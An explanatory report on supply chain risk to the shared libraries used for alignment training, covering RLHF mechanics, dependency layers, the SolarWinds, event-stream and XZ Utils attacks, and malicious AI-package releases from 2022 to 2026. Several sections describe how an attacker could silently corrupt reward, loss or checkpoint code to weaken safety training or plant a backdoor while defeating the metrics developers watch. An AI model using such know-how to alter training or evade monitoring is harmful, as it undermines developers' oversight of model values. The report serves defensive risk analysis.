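# Shared Alignment Training Libraries as a Software Supply Chain Risk

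## How alignment training comes to depend on shared software

Alignment training teaches a language model to follow instructions, human preferences and safety rules. It comes after pretraining, which teaches the model only to continue text. Most organisations install a training library, which is reusable code that runs alignment training, rather than write all the code themselves. The library in turn depends on packages that other people write and publish. These outside components make up the model's software supply chain. A supply chain attack corrupts one component to reach the people who use it.

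Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect of alignment training by giving two models the same unfinished sentence about the American president in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text about faith-based charities and plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 by alignment training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Developers also use alignment training to make models decline harmful requests, so a fault in it can affect safety even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

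### One training run

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set out the standard three-stage recipe. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to reproduce good answers to questions. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, except that the code counts only errors on the answer, not on the question. About 10,000 examples were enough for InstructGPT, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

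The second stage produces a reward model, a model that scores answers. Human judges, or another language model, see two answers to one prompt and mark the better one. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, written r(A) for answer A. A formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two such scores into a probability:

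P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the judges choosing A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, and equal scores give 0.5. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the judges' actual choice. For scores of 2 and 1, this loss is 0.31 if the judges chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. If they chose B, the update raises B's score relative to A's. Lambert writes the loss as one line of PyTorch, the general-purpose library that most of this software uses for its calculations.

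Reinforcement learning follows. The language model, which in this stage goes by the name of policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what people want. A policy that pursues it without limit finds answers that score well and serve nobody, so the InstructGPT team subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The objective is then to maximise

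average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's probability for it. It is zero when the two models agree. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for diverging. At β = 0.01, a divergence of 10 takes 0.1 off a reward of 2. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct a faulty reward, and the policy will learn the fault as readily as anything else.

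For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker often replaces the reward model. The checker is a short program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. DeepSeek trained R1, which popularised this method, in a long phase with checkers and then a final phase that also used preference reward models. Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs of answers. Training recipes have since grown longer, and several developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then use them all to teach a single final model. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

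### Which code computes what

OpenRLHF, a training library that volunteers maintain without dedicated funding, is a convenient example because its developers have documented which software does what. The paper *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that repeats until the policy stops improving. Packages from other projects handle most of the work in that loop.

| Step | Quantity | Component |
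|---|---|---|
| Generation | The policy's answers and the log-probability of each | vLLM, an engine for running language models quickly |
| Scoring | One reward per answer | The reward model, or a reward function that the user supplies |
| Drift | Log-probabilities of the same answers under the frozen starting model | The starting model, running in the training engine |
| Advantage | How much better each answer did than expected, after the drift penalty | OpenRLHF's own code, with a second network that predicts rewards |
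| Update | The loss, its gradients and the new weights | OpenRLHF's loss function and DeepSpeed, which spreads training over many GPUs |
| Coordination | Placement of the models and movement of data between them | Ray, a scheduler for distributed programs |

TRL, a library from the company Hugging Face, has a separate class for each stage: supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling, direct preference optimisation and GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, so it needs no second network. Hugging Face's *TRL* page on PyPI, the public server for Python packages, describes each class as a light wrapper around the training code in Transformers, another Hugging Face library. The page's GRPO example is about ten lines long. It specifies a model and a dataset and imports a ready-made reward function from TRL, so someone who runs it writes none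 of the code that computes the reward, the drift or the loss.

Developers borrow so much code largely for speed. Generating answers takes far longer than learning from them, and vLLM's developers put generation at up to 90% of training time for models that reason at length. Hugging Face's blog survey *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates that one H100 GPU would need 3.7 hours to generate 512 answers of 32,000 tokens each with a 32-billion-parameter model, for a single training step. A specialised generation engine can therefore save a lot of time. In a test by Hu and colleagues, OpenRLHF took 237 seconds for a job that took 855 with DeepSpeed-Chat, an older library. They credit the gain mainly to vLLM and Ray, two dependencies that OpenRLHF's maintainers do not control.

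### The layers underneath

A dependency is a package that another package needs, and an indirect dependency is a dependency of a dependency. Alignment training software is arranged roughly in layers. The training library is at the top and contains the logic of the recipe. In the layer below, vLLM or SGLang generates answers, DeepSpeed or Nvidia's Megatron-LM divides the training work among GPUs, and Ray coordinates these engines. PyTorch performs the calculations for nearly all of this software, and Transformers supplies the model definitions. The bottom layer consists of thousands of small packages, which few users could name, for ordinary tasks such as reading files or opening network connections.

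Different training libraries depend on the same few engines. The Hugging Face survey covers 16 open-source reinforcement learning libraries that generate and train in parallel. According to its tables, 14 of them can use vLLM, eight use Ray and five use DeepSpeed. Only Google's Tunix trains solely on JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. TRL and OpenRLHF are not among the 16, but both can also use vLLM and DeepSpeed. An organisation that changes its training library to reduce its exposure may therefore still depend on most of the same underlying software.

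Problems in the lower layers already affect the upper ones in ordinary use. The documentation of verl, a library that began at ByteDance, warns against using the 0.7 series of vLLM because its bugs may cause memory failures and unexpected errors. Hu and colleagues list reliance on Ray, vLLM and DeepSpeed among OpenRLHF's limitations, since an update to any of them may break compatibility. These failures tend to be visible, but accidental bugs in DeepSpeed and in OpenRLHF itself have also altered training without stopping it.

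Hu and colleagues count 8,523 lines of code in OpenRLHF's core, 19,071 in TRL's and 32,325 in verl's, few enough for a determined reviewer to read. The layers below contain far more code. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use and traced their dependencies. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 packages, with about 392 million lines of code in all. Dependencies add nearly four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves. The stack covers everything from data collection to serving users, so one alignment run installs much less than this. The total also omits some code because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for C and C++ components.

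### Who uses the shared libraries

The best recent figures are from March 2026, when Hugging Face released version 1.0 of TRL. Its announcement, *TRL v1.0* (2026), reports 3.0 million monthly downloads from PyPI for TRL, 101,600 for verl and 3,600 for OpenRLHF. On GitHub, where users can star projects they like or want to follow, verl leads with 20,200 stars, ahead of TRL with 17,800 and OpenRLHF with 9,200. Neither measure counts organisations. Automated systems that reinstall a package for every test inflate the download figures, which also omit people who install from source code, as OpenRLHF's instructions allow. Even so, the gap in downloads between TRL and the others is too wide for these distortions alone to explain.

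TRL also reaches people who never chose it. Two popular fine-tuning tools, Unsloth and Axolotl, include its training classes, and LLaMA-Factory, a tool with 69,000 stars, uses it for preference training. By Hugging Face's own account, breaking changes in TRL before version 1.0 "propagated instantly" into such projects, where a renamed argument or a different default setting caused problems. TRL has had at least sixteen releases since version 1.0, and a malicious change would reach these projects the same way as a legitimate one.

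Much less is public about the laboratories with the most capable models. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, and gives ChatGPT and Claude as examples of models that go through many rounds of it. Most of the public information comes from lists that the libraries' maintainers compile. verl's list of adopters and contributors includes ByteDance, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research, Nvidia's research arm and Amazon, and OpenRLHF's list includes Google, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. A listed company may have used the library in a product or only in one researcher's experiment. The evidence is stronger for ByteDance, which used verl to train its reasoning model Seed-Thinking-v1.5 and a preview model announced alongside Doubao-1.5-pro. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list, but this is only weak evidence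 that they don't use the libraries, because the lists are voluntary and incomplete, and Hugging Face says that most deployments of TRL are private.

Large companies write their own training libraries, including Google's Tunix, Nvidia's NeMo-RL and Meta's TorchForge, but it is not public whether they train their flagship models with them. All three libraries can use vLLM to generate answers. Even a laboratory with an entirely private training library might well share lower layers such as vLLM with everyone else. If the whole industry has a common point of failure, it is more plausibly in those layers than in TRL or verl, but there is no public inventory of the software laboratories use to confirm this.

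### How a change reaches a training run

A change to a library begins as a commit, a recorded edit to its source code. When the maintainers publish a new version, an automated release pipeline builds the package files from the source code and uploads them to a package registry, a public server such as PyPI from which users install software by name and version. PyPI shows a hash beside each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so users can check that they received the file the registry holds. A cryptographic signature also proves that the holder of a given key or identity approved the file. The files of verl 0.9.1 have hashes but no provenance attestation, a signed statement of which source and build system produced a file. PyPI describes itself as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

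Developers share models separately from the training libraries, as checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved file of a model's weights, often accompanied by configuration and code. Developers exchange checkpoints through hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face's. The example command that OpenRLHF gives its users fetches the starting model, the prompts and a finished reward model from that hub, identifying each only by name, without a hash. Users who follow the example train their model to give answers that score highly under a reward model that someone else trained.

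These routes offer an attacker three entry points. The first is a compromised dependency, a package the training library relies on whose published version contains hostile code. The attacker needs control of that package's registry account or release pipeline, but no access to the library itself. The second is a malicious commit to the training library's own source. The attacker must be a maintainer, steal a maintainer's access or get the change past review. The edit then stays public for as long as the project exists, so the attacker risks discovery if somebody reads it. The third is an altered checkpoint, which requires no change to any library. The attacker publishes or replaces a model file, and the harm can lie in the weights or in the code that comes with them. Weights are much harder to inspect than code, since no one can tell how a model will behave by reading them. Cesarano and Monperrus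 add that a checkpoint's hash identifies the file but not the training that produced it.

An attacker may aim to steal secrets, such as passwords, cloud credentials and access tokens, from the machine that runs the hostile code. Training machines hold many of these; even OpenRLHF's short example passes a token for an outside logging service. The code has to run only once, and it can work whether or not the machine is training a language model. In early 2026 attackers used a release of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, to steal secrets this way.

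The other harm, changing what the model learns, is harder for an attacker to achieve. The attacker has to alter one of the quantities in the training loop, or the reward model behind it, enough to shape the finished policy. The result might be a general weakening of the model's safety training, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature. A change that raises no error and leaves the usual measurements looking normal is called silent corruption. Developers watch the reward, the loss, the drift from the starting model and the scores on standard tests, so a crude change would probably show up in one of them. A careful change might not, because the attacker may control the code that computes the first three.

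The two harms require different evidence. A record of stolen credentials shows that attackers can get hostile code onto the machines of people who build AI systems, but not that anyone could use the same access to change a model's values unnoticed, let alone in many places at once. A change that works well against one training run may do nothing in the next, because organisations start from different models, use their own data and often write their own reward functions, and some keep old versions of packages for months. However, the formulas above are the same everywhere, and the code that evaluates them is largely the same too.

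The question is whether a single compromised package, malicious commit or altered checkpoint could change what models learn at many organisations before anyone noticed. The attacker's file would have to reach the training runs and have a lasting effect on the models. That effect would have to go undetected in measurements during training and in later tests, and all of this would have to happen at organisations with different set-ups.

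## What SolarWinds, event-stream and XZ Utils showed

The closest precedents for such an attack come from ordinary software. Between 2018 and 2024, attackers got malicious code into official releases of Orion, a commercial network-monitoring product from SolarWinds, and into two free packages, event-stream and XZ Utils. None of these attacks involved AI training, but investigators have documented them unusually well, and the malicious code reached users in much the same way as an update to a training library would.

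### SolarWinds: a compromised build system

SolarWinds sold its Orion software to large companies and much of the US federal government. Customers trusted the company's digital signature on every update. In 2019, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company's network. SolarWinds at first dated the break-in to September of that year (Krebs on Security, 2021). GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report from the US Congress's audit office, dates it to January, citing the company's chief executive.

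The intruders attacked the automated build system rather than the source code repository. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a report by one of the firms that investigated, describes a hidden program that swapped one source file for a malicious version during each build and restored the original afterwards. The intruders designed it to avoid build errors, which would have prompted the developers to investigate. They also did a test run, which SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* dates to October 2019, months before the malicious updates went out between March and June 2020.

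Anyone who reviewed the repository would therefore have found nothing wrong. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid, because SolarWinds had signed the file without knowing it had been altered. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) dates one such signature to 24 March 2020. The malicious code stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a few days would have seen nothing either.

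FireEye, a security company, was among the victims. In late November 2020 it received an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone for login codes, and staff established that the employee had not done this. FireEye's chief executive told Congress that more than 100 employees worked on the investigation (Mandia, 2021, *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*). They decided to take Orion apart only after exhausting nearly every other lead, and on 12 December they told SolarWinds what they had found. Other victims learned of their breaches only when the police or a business partner told them. According to SC Media, SolarWinds acknowledged that two earlier customer support inquiries appeared, in hindsight, to relate to the attack.

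### event-stream: a new maintainer

The event-stream package helps JavaScript programs handle streams of data. In 2018 it had about two million downloads a week from npm, the main JavaScript registry, and more than 1,500 other packages depended on it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs how the package changed hands. That summer its creator, an experienced developer who maintained more than 450 packages, accepted an offer of help from a stranger with the username right9ctrl and gave the stranger full publishing rights.

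The new maintainer made a few harmless edits and on 9 September added a small package called flatmap-stream as a dependency. A new version of flatmap-stream, released on 5 October, contained malicious code. Because event-stream automatically accepted newer versions of its dependency, people who installed event-stream then received that code.

The code targeted the Bitcoin wallet Copay, and npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* reports that it had no effect anywhere else. It acted when Copay's developers built a version for release, but not for internal testing, and the finished app then stole the keys of customers with large balances. Copay said at first that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

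Anyone could read the source, which was supposed to be the safeguard here. But CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* points out that npm did not require a published package to match its public repository, and the files that right9ctrl left on GitHub looked innocent. The maintainer also removed the new dependency from version 4.0.0 of event-stream, so someone reading the latest source code would not have seen it, while the many projects that stayed on version 3 kept receiving it.

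On 29 October a developer reported an odd warning in another tool, nodemon. The system that runs JavaScript programs had issued the warning because the malicious code called an outdated function. On 20 November another user suspected an attack, and npm removed the package six days later.

### XZ Utils: two years of earned trust

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools that a great deal of Linux software relies on, and Lasse Collin was its maintainer. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the activity of a contributor who used the name Jia Tan, starting with a trivial patch in October 2021. During 2022 several accounts, probably fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand over control. Collin answered that poor mental health had limited what he could do and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Jia Tan could change the repository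 directly by the end of that year and published a first release in March 2023.

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. This involvement looks unusual in retrospect, but *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such a contributor is still hard to distinguish from an honest enthusiast.

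In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code among the project's test files and published version 5.6.0. The hidden code was harmless without a second piece that activated it, which was only in the release archive that Linux distributions download to build their own packages. Collin confirms in *xz backdoor* that this second piece was never in the repository and that Jia Tan created and signed the archives. Jia Tan was a maintainer of the project and signed with their own key, not a stolen one. On an affected server, the code would have let the attacker run any command without logging in.

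Within ten days, the new version was causing memory errors in Red Hat's distributions. Jia Tan, the maintainer who dealt with them, offered a misleading fix, quietly corrected the malicious code and released 5.6.1 on 9 March. A year earlier, Jia Tan had also arranged to receive the bug reports on XZ from Google's automated testing service.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no security role, found the XZ Utils backdoor by accident. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes a failed remote login that took 0.807 seconds, up from 0.299. In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he explains that he was trying to reduce background activity on his machine for speed tests when he saw login processes using too much processor time, and then remembered a strange error from his database tests weeks before. He wrote that the discovery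 "required a lot of coincidences".

### Reach and impact

An attack's reach is the number of people or organisations that receive the malicious file, and its impact is the harm that follows. The two differed greatly in all three cases.

| | Orion | event-stream | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Up to 18,000 customers | About 8 million downloads | Mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions |
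| Known victims | About 100 organisations | "Several" wallet users | None |
| From malicious release to discovery | About 260 days | 46 days | 33 days |

The 18,000 figure comes from SolarWinds' download records. Some of those customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the code could not contact its operators. SolarWinds estimates from a sample of network records that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. SolarWinds has an obvious interest in a low number, but the White House's count was similar. HSToday's *Neuberger private sector partnership core in fixing SolarWinds hack building better defenses* quotes the adviser Anne Neuberger's total of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is under 1% of the downloads, but the count understates the damage. The victims included major technology companies and agencies that deal with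 national security, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats.

The event-stream download figure, from Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), is an even poorer guide to harm, because it counts downloads rather than people and the malicious code did nothing outside Copay. Arvanitis and colleagues say only that the attack directly affected "several users". The XZ backdoor could have done the most harm, since nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). But Freund found the backdoor weeks before it would have entered the main Debian and Red Hat releases, as Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) notes, and nobody has seen an attacker use it.

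These low numbers are only partly reassuring. The attackers behind Orion and event-stream chose to act against few of the people they reached, but they might have chosen to act against more. With XZ, the defenders were lucky. For training libraries, these cases mainly show the limits of download counts. TRL's millions of monthly downloads give some idea of how far a malicious release might spread, but almost no idea of how many models it would change.

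### What the usual checks missed

Signing failed in two ways. SolarWinds, an honest company, signed a file that its compromised system had altered, while at XZ the person with the right to sign was the attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus expect the SolarWinds problem to be worse in AI, because a single automated pipeline may publish Python packages, build the system images that run them and export model checkpoints, all with valid signatures. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and compares the results, an approach related to reproducible builds. An intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection. This approach would not have exposed the XZ attack, because three clean systems that build from the same compromised archive should all produce the same compromised program.

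Source review failed because, in each case, the source a reviewer would naturally read lacked some or all of the malicious code. Even a full review of OpenRLHF's core would protect a user only if the installed package matched what the reviewer read.

Testing did little better, because the malicious code ran only under certain conditions. Arvanitis and colleagues assessed the common defences and judged that running event-stream under observation would very probably have missed the attack, because those conditions would not have arisen. Tools that examine code without running it usually look at the development version, which was clean. Pinning dependencies to known versions would have delayed the attack only until somebody updated. Arvanitis and colleagues were more hopeful about restricting each package to the permissions it needs, since flatmap-stream was only meant to transform data and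 did not need access to the file system.

Package managers have since added a waiting period for new releases, so that other people have time to spot a bad one. A seven-day wait would not have stopped any of these three attacks, because even the one discovered fastest took 33 days to come to light. A wait can stop cruder attacks if the package manager enforces it. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a developer who installed a malicious package in May 2026, 77 minutes after it was published. The project was set to wait seven days, but its package manager was too old to support the setting and ignored it without a warning. Attackers also still use official update channels. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a malicious update to a security product had gone to nearly 3,000 customer servers.

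The discovery of the SolarWinds attack began with a phone registration, event-stream with a warning about an outdated function, and XZ Utils with half a second of delay, rather than with a check on the software itself. These cases don't show that attackers always leave such clues, because an attack that left none might still be undiscovered.

### How far the comparison with training goes

The comparison holds well up to the moment of installation. OpenRLHF depends on volunteers, as XZ did, and a tired maintainer of a small package deep in the training stack could face the same pressure as Collin. A team that installs its training library straight from the repository avoids the risk that the published package differs from the repository's code, but it will normally still get the dependencies from PyPI.

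The comparison weakens after installation. The attackers in these cases wanted access to a machine or the secrets on it, so most of their work was done once the code ran in the right place. The SolarWinds hackers could then inspect each victim remotely and decide what to do next. A change to a model, by contrast, must survive whatever training follows and still affect the model's behaviour months later. Someone attacking a model would also usually get little feedback, because few outsiders can watch a private training run or find out why a change had no effect. The SolarWinds hackers could test their method inside the company's own build system, and Jia Tan could see the bug reports and repair the code.

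The attack on event-stream relied on close knowledge of how one open-source program was built, and its narrow target helped keep it hidden. A change meant to alter models at many organisations would also be harder to hide, because it could not be so selective and more people could notice something odd. In none of the three cases did malicious code stay hidden for long while active everywhere it was installed.

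In other respects training may be easier to attack. A library that computes rewards and losses is meant to change what a model learns, so the confinement that might have stopped flatmap-stream would not separate a wrong calculation from a correct one. A wrong calculation also need not slow anything down or call an outdated function. Clean-up is harder too, because a model keeps the effects of its training after the library is repaired, whereas npm could delete a package and Debian could return to an older version. The model's developer would first have to know which version of the library was used to train it. GAO found that uneven record-keeping at federal agencies had limited the evidence investigators could collect after the SolarWinds attack, and a laboratory without good records of its training runs would have the same problem.

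An attacker who has already got code onto a training machine may leave the model alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that malicious model packages are often more reliable than backdoors that a model has to learn, because they run as ordinary code.

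## Malicious releases of AI packages, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, attackers have used PyPI to publish malicious versions of at least seven packages used to train or run AI models. The malicious code stole credentials or other private data in six cases and mined cryptocurrency in the seventh, Ultralytics. Investigators have not described any code in these packages that changed what a model learned.

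| Package and date | Entry point | Time online | Aim | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | A package with the same name as a real one | About 5 days | Private files and keys | Unclear |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Release pipeline, then an old access token | About 22 hours in total | Cryptocurrency mining | Google Colab and users |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Access token exposed through the Trivy scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes | Credentials | Users |
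| xinference, April 2026 | Secrets stolen from the build system | Unclear | Credentials | Users |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Publishing account, method unknown | About 42 minutes | Credentials | Socket, a security company |
| mistralai, May 2026 | A developer's device | About 3 hours | Credentials | Microsoft |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Unknown | Under an hour | Credentials | Unclear |

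### PyTorch's nightly builds and Ultralytics

PyTorch publishes stable releases for general use and "nightly" builds for people who want to try the latest changes. In December 2022 the nightly builds for Linux depended on torchtriton, a package that helps PyTorch run efficiently on GPUs. PyTorch distributed torchtriton from its own server, but somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, which required no access to PyTorch's source code, accounts or servers. As PyTorch (2022) explained, the installer gave PyPI precedence, so people who installed a nightly build between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package.

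The package uploaded private files and settings from the user's machine, but only if a program explicitly imported it, which PyTorch does not do by default. Stable releases were unaffected. PyTorch's maintainers learned of the problem on the afternoon of 30 December, dropped the dependency and reserved the name of its replacement on PyPI. Wiz (2022), a security company, reports that the uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. This attack reached a lower layer of the training software than any of the other six, but few organisations are likely to run an important training job on a nightly build.

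Ultralytics makes popular software for recognising objects in images. In December 2024 attackers compromised its automated release pipeline, which then published two malicious versions. After the maintainers removed both, the attackers published two more using an access token that the project had never revoked. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests that the token may have been left over from an older way of publishing. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the project had fixed the weakness in its pipeline that August but reintroduced it ten days later.

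Cryptocurrency mining is hard to hide because it uses a lot of processor time. The first public complaint came about three hours after the first malicious release, from a user of Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers. Google had blocked the user's account for mining. Other people noticed their processors running at full capacity, and one user found that the package on PyPI did not match the source code on GitHub. Even so, the first malicious version stayed online for more than nine hours after the Colab complaint.

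### LiteLLM and xinference

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, began with the compromise of Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their automated checks, which let the attackers obtain a token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. On 24 March they used it to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that nobody had pushed malicious code to the main branch of the repository. The developers also compared earlier releases with the source code and found that they matched.

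LiteLLM's developers say the malicious release was online for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, which is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the time down. The first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI took about as long again to block the package. The developers themselves advise people to check their version if they installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day, a window of more than five hours.

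PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 over the whole period, so about 46% of the expected installs fetched a malicious version. PyPI puts the share at 40% to 50% and infers that these users had not pinned LiteLLM to a known version. Users of LiteLLM's official system image were not affected because its developers pin the packages in it.

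*LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that the stolen credentials may have belonged to more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build and test pipelines. If so, there were more exposed pipelines than downloads. Some pipelines may have installed LiteLLM from a shared copy, or the count may include pipelines whose secrets were accessible from a compromised machine. Press reports also linked LiteLLM to a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data to AI laboratories. Those reports were about theft, but someone who broke into such a supplier might also be able to alter training data.

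A month later, attackers targeted xinference, which runs open models on a user's own servers. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, they submitted a malicious change to the project, and its automated build system exposed secrets while processing it. Three malicious releases followed. Gurucul's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Attack* recounts that on 22 April a user noticed unusual server activity during installation, and that the head of the company behind xinference confirmed the project was "under attack". The malicious code resembled that of TeamPCP, the group that researchers blame for the LiteLLM attack. Satou's *TeamPCP strikes again* (2026) at first attributed the attack to the group, then added that TeamPCP had denied it and blamed a copycat.

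### PyTorch Lightning

PyTorch Lightning is the most relevant of the seven packages because it is a training framework. It supplies the loop that computes the loss and gradients and updates the weights, which developers write themselves in an ordinary PyTorch program. It also spreads the work over several GPUs and saves checkpoints, while the developer defines the model and the loss. Lightning is not specific to alignment training, and TRL and OpenRLHF rely on Transformers and DeepSpeed instead. But an attacker who controls Lightning's code can access the calculations that determine what a model learns.

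On 30 April 2026, someone published a malicious version of PyTorch Lightning, 2.6.2, and 13 minutes later another, 2.6.3. The second contained the same malicious code with small changes to avoid detection, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. Socket, which scans new packages automatically, flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload. PyPI then blocked the whole project, after the malicious versions had been available for about 42 minutes.

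Sonatype, also a security company, attributes the releases to a compromised publishing account, but Lightning AI, which develops the framework, described the cause in its advisory as still under investigation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces the advisory, and a copy from late June, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), has the same wording. Hopper (2026), who writes a handbook on Python tools, found no release on GitHub that matched either malicious version, and the latest there was still 2.6.1, from January. As with event-stream, someone who read only the public source code would have missed the attack.

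The malicious code started in the background when a program imported Lightning, and the user saw nothing unusual. It searched for credentials for cloud services and developer accounts, then tried to use them to publish infected versions of other packages. Lightning AI also described the code as a credential harvester, and another database entry, GCVE's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026), classifies it as one. None of these accounts mentions any change to losses, gradients or saved weights. They don't completely rule out such a change, because Sonatype found that the code also tried to download another program from the attackers' server, and that program may have behaved differently on different machines.

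The attack also spread to Intercom, which makes customer service software and has no obvious connection to model training. According to Socket, as reported in VPNCentral's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, Intercom traced the compromise of its packages to a developer who had installed pyannote-audio, a speech analysis package that depended on Lightning. Intercom confirms in its own advisory, OSV's *Compromised version of intercom-client published to npm*, that the attackers used a compromised developer account and bypassed its build pipeline. In its status updates, *Investigation continues*, Intercom reported no evidence of access to customer data. It revoked the certificate it used to sign its iPhone software, in case the attackers had obtained it.

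### How many people received the Lightning releases

A rough estimate starts from Lightning's normal traffic of about 300,000 downloads a day:

300,000 × 42 / 1,440 = 8,750 downloads

Here 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Using Hopper's daily average of 311,000 downloads raises the result to about 9,070. Both figures assume that downloads arrive evenly through the day and every user requests the newest version. PyPI's LiteLLM data suggest that the second assumption is wrong. If 40% to 50% of Lightning users also did not pin a version, they downloaded the malicious releases about 3,500 to 4,400 times.

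Sources also differ on the package's name. The project publishes on PyPI as both "lightning" and "pytorch-lightning". Hopper's figure is for "lightning", and Sonatype gives that name for the two releases, but the official database entries list the incident under "pytorch-lightning". Combining traffic for both names would give a higher estimate, but it would be too high if the attackers published under only one.

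Even an exact download count would be a poor estimate of the number of victims. Automated reinstallation inflates the count, as it does TRL's figures. The count also includes people who downloaded Lightning but never imported it, and so never started the malicious code. But it may miss victims too, because many companies keep an internal copy of PyPI's packages, and one download to that copy can supply hundreds of machines.

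The LiteLLM figures of more than 119,000 downloads and 2,500 organisations work out at about 48 downloads per organisation. At the same ratio, Lightning's malicious releases would have reached about 70 to 180 organisations. This estimate is very rough, and the real number could easily be outside this range because the two packages have different users.

The effect of an attack on training depends on how many training runs used the malicious version, and this number could be far smaller. Most long runs would have started before the attack, with an older version installed. But blocking a package on PyPI does not remove it from machines that have already installed it. A training environment built during those 42 minutes would have kept the malicious version until someone noticed, possibly through an entire run. Lightning AI told affected users to rebuild their systems and replace all their credentials,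 but did not discuss models they might have trained in the meantime.

### mistralai and Microsoft's Agent Framework

In May 2026, after attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools, a worm (malicious code that spreads by itself) moved between software packages. It affected a developer's device at Mistral AI, a French company that trains its own language models, and led to malicious versions of Mistral's packages. The company's PyPI package, mistralai, connects programs to its models. The malicious version stole credentials from machines that imported it and was online for about three hours on 12 May, according to Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026). The malicious JavaScript versions did not work because they referred to a file that did not exist.

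Mistral normally publishes through PyPI's trusted publishing system, which replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials. The attacker's upload bypassed this system, and GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) notes that the repository contained no matching version. PyPI allows a project to use both trusted publishing and ordinary tokens, which also left Ultralytics exposed. Mistral's investigation, which it closed after two days, found no effect on its global infrastructure. The case shows that such an attack can reach a developer at a company that builds language models, but Mistral has not reported that this one reached any training system.

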